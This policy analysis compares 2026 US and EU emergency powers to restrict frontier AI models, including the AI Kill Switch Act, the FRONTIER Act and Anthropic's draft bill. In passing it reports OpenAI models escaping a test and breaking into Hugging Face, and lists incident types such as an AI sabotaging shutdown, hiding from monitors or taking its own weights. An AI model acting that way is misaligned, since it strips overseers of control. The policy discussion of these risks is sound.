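An attacker with a powerful model could do serious damage within hours. Legislatures and most courts take longer to reach a decision, and when many people share a decision, each can blame the others if it goes wrong. Supporters of executive discretion therefore argue that one named official should have the power to act alone and should answer for the result.

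The June order supports the argument that the executive can act quickly, since no legislature could have acted within about a day of Amazon's warning. It gives weaker support to the argument that executive discretion makes accountability clear. Lutnick signed the letter, but Sacks gave the fullest public explanation and the head of BIS pointed to CAISI for the technical assessment, so no single official would answer for the evidence. Voters can hold a president responsible, but only at elections, when they are also judging everything else the president has done.

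Acting quickly also does not require final authority. An official could suspend a model within hours and defend the decision in court the following week, without any delay in taking the model offline. The need for speed therefore supports giving officials discretion to act quickly, but not exempting them from later review. The need for accountability is a reason to require a written record.

### Requests instead of orders

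In 2026 the US government exercised much of its discretion over AI without issuing an order. That spring, Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, from about 50 organisations to about 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was worried about misuse, and it thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve that many organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

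According to Transformer, the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no threshold for deciding when to do so. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The request appears to have only delayed the expansion. After weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic extended the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026).

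The worry about computing power shows one risk of informal requests. The government wanted to prevent misuse, but because the NSA was using Mythos, it was also a customer that wanted better service. A statute that allowed restrictions only for urgent danger would have excluded the second motive, or at least made officials hide it, whereas they could combine the two in a private request.

In June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, went further and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Trump's order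 of June 2 expressly did not authorise any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of AI models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Because OpenAI agreed voluntarily, officials could approve its customers without contradicting the order.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to sources cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. The NSA was also considering broader rules, such as requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work and giving the agency a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

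One of the Reuters sources estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months of work, when some estimates placed Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." His objection would apply equally to a formal order. It is weaker if the aim is only to give organisations time to replace vulnerable encryption, because a delay of a few months would be useful even if foreign researchers eventually caught up.

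Companies comply partly because the government can make life difficult for those that refuse, and after June 12 every developer knew that it could impose export controls overnight. HSF Kramer warns that this threat makes it risky to stay out of the "voluntary" review process, and suggests that negotiating may get better and faster results than suing. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible. But companies also have reasons other than fear. Axios reports that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order, and Altman has said publicly that the government was right to make the decisions on cryptography.

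Requests have advantages over orders. A company can argue back or propose something narrower, and a request need not alert an adversary. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" but calls its handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. Republican Senator Josh Hawley was also glad that the administration was doing some testing informally, but he wanted "a little more process around it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

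An order, even one as thin as Lutnick's letter, has a date, a signature and a legal basis that lawyers can dispute. A request may leave no public record of the danger officials saw, the evidence they had, what they threatened or when the restriction should end. Without a formal decision, a company or its customers would struggle to find anything to challenge in court. Outsiders may not know whether a restriction exists. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had paused their cryptography work, while the Reuters sources said that all three had. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not identify them, so outsiders cannot check whether they were dangerous.

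## The case for predefined triggers

When Fable 5 came back online, other developers still did not know what would lead officials to restrict a model. Maldonado points out that the June settlement left no published standard for what had prompted the order or what had satisfied the government. She wants Congress to enact defined capability thresholds so that companies and their customers know the rules in advance. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that "[e]mergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He complains that Washington had to improvise with a trade law not designed for AI.

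### What a fixed condition offers

A rule helps developers and their customers plan, and a developer that knows what condition triggers a restriction can test for that condition before release. Maldonado calls the present uncertainty a "standing risk premium" on frontier AI. She also expects it to make companies less candid, since a company whose vulnerability report leads to a recall may report less the next time.

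She proposes that the government tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a set period to repair the flaw, with regulators imposing harsher measures only if the repair fails. A failed repair is a good trigger because both sides can check it by running the same test again. She would also have Congress set up a standard rating system for jailbreaks, like the one the software industry uses for security flaws, so that regulators and developers mean the same thing by "severe".

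Triggers also help officials treat similar models alike. In June Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether rival models were just as dangerous. If the government had published a test beforehand, it could have run it on every leading model and restricted all that failed. But a rule based on a test can still be unfair, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how many people use them and how well their safeguards work.

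Officials also have reasons to delay. Shutting down a popular model angers its users immediately, and if an official waits, the harm may never happen. Some officials may be close to the company, or work for an agency that uses the model, as the National Security Agency used Mythos. A mandatory trigger removes the option of waiting. It also protects cautious officials who act, because critics have to blame the statute instead.

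### Time inconsistency

The economic argument for rules holds even when officials are honest, competent and well informed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always does what is best in the current situation can end up worse off than one that follows a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it says it will not build dams or levees to protect them. But if people build anyway, protecting the houses becomes the best option, and a sensible government will pay for it. People expect this, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. Each decision is reasonable at the time, but the government takes the houses as given, even though people built them only because they expected protection. A law against building on the flood plain would avoid the whole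 expense.

Economists call a promise like this one time-inconsistent, because the government will have good reason to break it when the time comes. The economist Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that until Kydland and Prescott's paper, the case for rules in monetary policy had the obvious weakness that officials with discretion could choose any good policy a rule would produce. Kydland and Prescott answered that people behave differently when they know that officials have no choice.

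The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a government warns that it will suspend any model that can break into well-defended networks. A developer releases one with weak safeguards, and within a few months hospitals and banks depend on it. Suspending it would now do far more damage than at launch, so a reasonable official asks the developer to fix it and leaves it running. Developers that expect this have an incentive to win customers quickly and spend less on safeguards. If the law required the official to suspend the model, developers would have more reason to make it safe before release.

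Too much discretion can also discourage investment. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* describes a government that is tempted to tax factories heavily once companies have built them and can no longer move them. Companies that expect the tax may never build. A developer that has already paid to train a model is similarly exposed when officials decide what it must promise to get permission to sell the model. To reassure that developer, a law would have to limit what officials can demand as well as require them to act.

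Even on this theory, rules are not always better than discretion. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) explains that officials with discretion can make believable threats if they are independent of politics and known for keeping their word. Discretion is also more useful when problems are hard to predict, as AI emergencies are. But the officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June answered to the president and were not politically independent.

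A statute does not fully solve the problem either, since legislators can repeal it. *Money and Banking* expects that Congress would replace a law against bank bailouts in a crisis, much as it authorised bailouts in 2008, and argues that a government can rule out bailouts only by making sure that the alternative is not an economic disaster. Similarly, developers will not believe that the government will suspend a widely used model unless its users could manage without it for a while. Backup systems therefore make a trigger more credible as well as less harmful.

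### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. The bill's posted draft is dated July 13, before either company disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization Review (2026). In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress began in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

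#### Which companies and models it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets scope thresholds of $100 million in training computation and $500 million in annual revenue. The first figure is based on American cloud-computing prices, so a company that built its own data centre may have paid less and still exceed the threshold. The second counts the gross revenue that a company and its affiliates earned "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to others. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

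The revenue test could leave a large gap. If "such technology" means the particular system, a newly launched model has no revenue from the previous year and falls outside the bill, no matter who made it. If the phrase covers all of a company's large models, only new companies are exempt.

These figures are also temporary. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year afterwards, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, must update the definitions of covered companies and technology. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses and what the systems can do, but also allows any others the Secretary considers relevant. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agency would also decide which incidents count, but the posted text requires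 annual updates only to the definitions of companies and technology.

Annual updates would keep the thresholds from going out of date as training gets cheaper. They would also make the law less predictable, since a model not covered this year could be covered the next. A hostile Secretary could lower the revenue threshold to cover a particular company, but only by a public rule.

#### What companies must be able to do

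Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, which is a long time in an emergency.

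Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects to the focus on shutdown mechanisms. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that AI systems are "not yet at the point" where they seize computers and cannot be shut down. He prefers mandatory monitoring. His objection applies mainly to the technical requirement. A company that can switch off a model may still refuse to, and the government then needs the legal power to compel it. In September the Senate blocked a separate bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to install a shutdown capability.

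#### The four kinds of incident

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
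- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses) or other structured testing. *Broadband Breakfast* notes that the Hugging Face breach began during a test.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. Read literally, the definition could cover a coding assistant that deletes a file nobody asked it to delete. The threshold of 10 deaths is specific, but a Secretary who could not prove that a model had caused the deaths might still be able to act on the ground that it had pursued an unintended goal.

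Some of the bill's supporters describe a broader power than the text provides. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, the words "credible risk" appear only in the passage on the milder measures that companies might have to keep ready, not in the passage on emergency orders.

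#### The order, the appeal and the fines

Before ordering a proportionate response, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu writes that the government would restrict a model first and shut it down only if lesser measures were not enough. The text does not require this order, so the Secretary could start with a shutdown if it was proportionate.

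The company must then preserve the model's weights and usage records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary checks compliance and sends Congress a report on the incident and the order.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that uses its full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer from the official who issued the order. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require the company to ask the Secretary first and sets no deadline for the court's decision.

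Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Either fine requires prior notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the annual qualifying revenue of a company that only just met the revenue test. The Secretary must consider good-faith efforts when setting the amount.

#### A trigger that officials can ignore

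Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order when the trigger is met but does not have to. After an incident that killed 10 people, the Secretary could choose not to act and would not have to explain why. The report to Congress is due only if there is an order, and the bill exempts companies' nonpublic incident reports from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might never learn that an incident had met the trigger.

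The Act would not solve the flood-plain problem, because developers could still bet that the Secretary would hesitate to suspend a model that many people depended on.

Replacing "may" with "shall" would make the trigger mandatory, but the Secretary would then have to respond to every minor case of a model pursuing an unintended goal. Even if the response were small, the department would have to investigate each case and issue an order. A mandatory trigger would therefore need a much narrower definition of loss of control. Drafters can define a permissive trigger less exactly because officials can choose not to use it in trivial cases.

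### Prompt corrective action in American banking

American bank regulators have worked under mandatory triggers since 1991. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, traces these triggers to weak oversight of banks and savings institutions during the 1980s crisis. Before the 1991 law, according to Buol and Vaughan, supervisors had almost complete discretion over when to close a bank. They could let a weak bank stay open to avoid the cost of liquidating it. Bankers who expected such leniency had less reason to keep their banks strong.

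Under the system, called prompt corrective action, the regulator's duties depend on a bank's capital. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything it owned and paid its debts. As capital falls, the bank can absorb fewer losses before they reach depositors and the government fund that insures them. The U.S. Code's *Title 12* sets out five capital categories.

| Category | Capital | Main consequence |
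|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Significantly above the minimum on every measure | The bank may not make payouts to its owners that would leave it undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | At or above the minimum on every measure | The same limit on payouts |
| Undercapitalised | Below the minimum on any measure | The bank must submit a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and acquisitions |
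| Significantly undercapitalised | Significantly below the minimum on any measure | The regulator must take at least one action from a list, such as making the bank raise capital, shrink or dismiss directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Below a floor that regulators must set at 2% of total assets or higher | The regulator has 90 days to put the bank under a conservator or receiver, unless it documents why another course would work better |

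A conservator runs a failing bank, while a receiver winds it up. The U.S. Code sets a similar 90-day deadline for credit unions.

Regulators still have choices under this system. When a bank is significantly undercapitalised, they must act, but they can choose from a long list of measures that includes any other action they think would work better. The same duty applies when an undercapitalised bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out. The law therefore treats failure to fix the problem as a reason for harsher measures, as Maldonado would for AI. Regulators can also make an exception to the 90-day deadline if they justify it in writing.

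### Whether the banking triggers worked

More than 300 insured banks and savings institutions failed between 2007 and mid-2011, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that regulators had applied the triggers appropriately, and attributed the disappointing results to the triggers' reliance on capital and to the sudden, severe downturn (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

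Capital is a late warning sign. A bank can grow recklessly or depend on depositors who are likely to flee, and its capital may look healthy until it has to recognise its losses. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concludes that the triggers have not achieved one of their main goals, preventing widespread losses to the insurance fund.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 while still counted as well capitalised, so the law had never obliged regulators to act. Its assets had grown by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. It held a high share of deposits above the insurance limit, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, and rising interest rates hurt it. Yet GAO found that its capital measures were strong in 2022.

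Regulators could have acted against Silicon Valley Bank without a predefined trigger. GAO found that they had identified concerns as early as 2018 at both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same month. The Federal Reserve's local branch still rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory until 2022. According to GAO, it downgraded the bank that June and began work on an enforcement action in August, but had not finished the action when the bank failed. The two failures may cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

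Silicon Valley Bank's failure therefore doesn't support relying on discretion either. The trigger measured the wrong thing, and officials who saw other warning signs were too slow to use their powers. GAO thinks the Federal Reserve's internal procedures may have contributed to the delay, because they often lacked measurable criteria for when examiners should take stronger action. GAO recommends adding triggers based on signs such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management, and had suggested in 2011 that regulators consider this. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on the recommendation.

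The number of failed banks is also weak evidence of how many the triggers saved. The triggers are partly meant to make bankers keep more capital so that their banks never come near the thresholds, and a count of failures leaves out the banks that did so. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to estimate how many banks would have failed under the old system.

An incident threshold for AI would also trigger late, and the tests behind a capability threshold are much less settled than bank accounting. Regulators had decades of bank failures to learn from and still chose a measure that missed Silicon Valley Bank's problems. Drafters of AI triggers have far fewer cases, so they have good reason to use several measures and to let officials act when none of them has been met.

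### Companies' own if-then commitments

Several AI companies set triggers for themselves before any legislature did. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities called for precautions the company did not yet have, and resume once they were in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks of their own.

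These commitments have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It had not confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, so it acted earlier than a strict reading of its rule required. But the extra protections were a far smaller burden than stopping development would have been.

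In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals continued. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's change of policy fits Kydland and Prescott's account quite well. A promise to pause was easy to make in 2023, when the company did not expect to have to pause soon. By 2026 its models were much more capable, competition was intense, and a pause would have been expensive. Anthropic may have sincerely concluded that the promise was a mistake. But a company that can rewrite its own trigger can do so just when the trigger is about to apply, so rivals and customers have reason to doubt the promise from the start.

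Outside enforcement would make such a promise harder to abandon, since a company cannot repeal a statute by itself. It would also answer much of Anthropic's objection, because a law could require every large developer in the country to pause under the same conditions. Such a law could not require foreign developers to pause, so companies could still argue that pausing would give China the lead.

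## The case for a power with a legal test, review and an expiry date

Supporters of a bounded power can argue that officials need some room for judgement, because Silicon Valley Bank failed without meeting the trigger that would have obliged regulators to act. They can also argue that officials need limits, because in his June order Lutnick restricted two models "until further notice" and published no evidence. Under a bounded power, officials would decide whether to impose a restriction, but the law would set how great a danger justifies one, what evidence they must produce, who reviews the decision and when the restriction ends.

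Drafters can set a legal test, a review process and an expiry date without predicting what AI models will do. A 30-day limit works as well for a model that helps someone build a pathogen as for one that escapes its developer's servers. The legal test gives a reviewer a standard to check the order against, and a written finding makes it harder for officials to change their reasons later. An expiry date requires officials to justify the order again or let it lapse, rather than leaving the company to persuade them to lift it.

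### The main proposals and their status

The most detailed American version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the think tank FAI, the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

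LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing the committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models. The House has been slow to vote on AI bills. None of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

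Anthropic has its own version. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a list of policy options, and later gave some congressional offices a confidential draft bill based on those options. Politico reported on the draft on October 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, after several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

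The Senate majority leader, John Thune, has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl's sources, reports that the three were close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, has proposed simpler limits: a written finding, notice to Congress within 48 hours and expiry after 30 days.

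The European Union already has a broadly similar power. Article 93 of the EU AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse.

| Power | Test | Evidence | Reviewer | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Preliminary view that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A statement of the preliminary basis | A hearing held by the Commerce Department | 45 days at most |
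| FRONTIER Act, final order | Finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | Written facts and reasons, plus a technical assessment if Commerce has published methods | Federal district court in Washington, after the order | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, from three named causes | The case that Commerce makes in court | The same court, before any suspension | Anthropic's framework suggests that emergency measures end after a set period unless a court upholds them |
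| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | The Commission's evaluation, if it asks the provider to reduce a systemic risk | EU Court of Justice, which can cancel a fine | None |

### How great a danger

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use almost the same numerical thresholds. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The risk is imminent when it is "present or impending".

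The bill doesn't say how likely the harm must be. One Secretary might consider a one per cent chance of a pandemic "material" and another might not. Supporters of a bounded power want to leave this kind of judgement open, because the acceptable probability depends on how bad the harm would be and how much people would lose without the model.

The two texts differ more on causes. Anthropic's draft covers a biological weapon, a model that evades its developer's control, and a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A list of causes works partly like a trigger. It stops an official from treating a political embarrassment as an emergency, but it also prevents the official from using the power against a danger that nobody thought to list.

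The FRONTIER Act also addresses part of the June dispute over whether other models could do the same things. It excludes risks from information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's finding that rival models could spot the same software flaws would not fit this exclusion, because those rivals are foundation models too. The company could still argue that the help was "publicly available", since the bill's clause on weapons does not cover publicly available assistance.

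Article 93 allows the European Commission to request measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The next item in the same list, which covers withdrawal and recall, does not repeat that condition. Read literally, the article applies the stricter test to the milder measure. The general EU principle of proportionality should still prevent the most obvious abuses, because it requires EU institutions to go no further than necessary.

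### What officials must put in writing

Under the FRONTIER Act, every order must identify the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, and state what would have to happen for the Secretary to lift the order. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must describe the repair. In June, Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether officials had asked for a repair. A written order like this would have settled the question.

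The rules on technical evidence are weaker. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, and the section on emergency orders doesn't require it to publish any. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but doesn't need that official's agreement. A Secretary could overrule the department's specialists, although a court might later ask for an explanation.

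Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, with a classified annex if needed. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn the official reason for a shutdown until weeks after losing access to the model.

In its framework, Anthropic suggests a tighter limit on evidence, which it calls "cabined discretion". The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a developer's failure to publish a required report, or on an independent evaluation that found a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It could not rely on its own view of the risk. This is close to a permissive trigger. It would stop officials from inventing a danger, but also from acting on good intelligence that the evaluators had never seen.

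### Review before the order or after it

The biggest difference between the two American bills is when a judge becomes involved. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must petition a federal court and make its case before acting. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the company goes to court afterward, possibly much later.

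If the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 1, the company has until June 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must show the company all the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary makes the decision or picks the officer who runs the hearing. The provisional order lapses by July 16 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. Only a final order gives the company the right to ordinary court review.

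The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order that short could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution, but a claim that the Secretary used a valid power for a bad reason would not clearly qualify. For the first few weeks, the bill therefore relies on the department to review itself, which is a weak substitute for the outside review that a bounded power is supposed to include.

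Drafters could fix this fairly easily by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or two while it stays in force. This would give the company an early hearing without delaying the government's action. The duty to show the company "all information" might cause more trouble, because the bill makes no exception to it for intelligence sources. A Secretary with classified evidence might have to leave it out and defend the order with the remaining evidence. An exception that let a judge see classified evidence in private would help.

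### When the order ends

A final order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. Because there is no cap on renewals, the 90-day limit works only if somebody takes those findings seriously. The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would force officials to reconsider sooner. A short limit suits a jailbreak that a company can patch in days, but it works less well for a danger whose fix depends on slow work outside the company, such as hospitals replacing vulnerable software.

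The bill also requires the Secretary to lift an order early once the company has met the order's stated conditions or the danger is no longer imminent. The company can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. In June, Anthropic's promises to the government came to include computing power for government research. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have argued that such a promise was unrelated to the danger and that officials could not insist on it.

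Neither bill would achieve much if officials could use another law instead. The FRONTIER Act therefore makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any restriction that bypassed this procedure. But the clause applies only when officials cite that ground, and Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same risk and argue that the clause did not apply.

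Anthropic's draft appears to close that gap, since Stanciuc describes it as barring any other agency or official from suspending a model. It also restricts the states more than the FRONTIER Act does. Hashim writes that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. Blocking every other way to suspend a model makes sense if the remaining power works, but if that power is too narrow, the law would leave the country less protected than before.

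### Graduated remedies

Under many of these designs, officials would try mild measures before severe ones. Maldonado's version starts with a confidential warning, which keeps attackers from learning of the flaw, and a deadline for repairs. In a fuller sequence, if the repair fails, officials first restrict the dangerous capability or who can use it, and suspend the whole model only if that is not enough.

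The FRONTIER Act includes most of this sequence. The Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance afterwards. The bill sets no minimum time for repairs, so an official could give a company 90 minutes, as an Anthropic source says happened in June, and argue that this met the requirement.

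An order can also cover only some users, uses or ways of reaching the model, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. The last option would suit a case like Fable 5, where the government could have barred the model until Anthropic added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Under the bill, the Secretary does not have to start with a partial restriction but must lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent the imminent risk. A company could use that duty to get an excessive shutdown narrowed.

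Anthropic proposes a different sequence, in which an agency could fine a developer, then forbid it to release further models until it corrected the violation, and restrict a model already in use only "in extreme cases". The ban on new releases puts pressure on the company without hurting current customers. But it is more a punishment for careless developers than an emergency measure, because it does nothing about a dangerous model that people are already using.

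The EU sequence has the most steps before a restriction. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a concrete risk. The Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no deadline for these steps, and several are optional, so the process could be quick or last for months.

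The model stays available while officials go through the steps. If several companies know about a jailbreak, as officials claimed in June, one of them may leak it before the repair is ready. Officials must therefore be able to skip steps, and those in a hurry will often want to. The milder steps also depend on technical controls that the provider must build in advance. Without these controls, an order aimed at some users can become a shutdown for everyone, as it did in June.

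### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, a safety code shared by the leading companies and international governance (陈, 2026, *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*). In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under this law developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

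The plan combines two of the approaches to emergency power. An official would use judgement to decide whether to block a risky training run. The waiting period would work more like a mandatory trigger, because it would begin whenever a company had a much stronger model, even if nobody had found a specific danger. It would also apply before release, when a company has fewer customers to disappoint and the flood-plain problem is smaller.

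David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, often because they helped write the rules. 陈 explains how Anthropic's earlier proposals could lead to this. Established companies could adapt to the rules most cheaply, while newcomers would find it very expensive to enter the market.

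One reply is that the expensive duties apply only to companies that are already big. Anthropic's framework covers developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to hire a licensed verifier to assess them only if they have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both measured over three years. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte argues that tying the rules to heavy research spending leaves smaller innovators free to build technology. A startup could still face the costs just as it was becoming a serious rival.

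An emergency power places little burden on a newcomer unless officials use it. The better evidence of regulatory capture in that part of the law is in the clauses that protect Anthropic from the government. Hashim reports that under the company's draft, the judge must consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, although Anthropic's framework had suggested exploring a licensing system. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

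These critics want stronger regulation, whereas Sacks was attacking a plan for more regulation. Both complaints can be right, since a company can support costly duties that burden its rivals and also want to make it hard for the government to act. But Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to competition to want a judge involved. Four months earlier, officials had forced two of its models offline on evidence it still disputes. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, accepts that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company.

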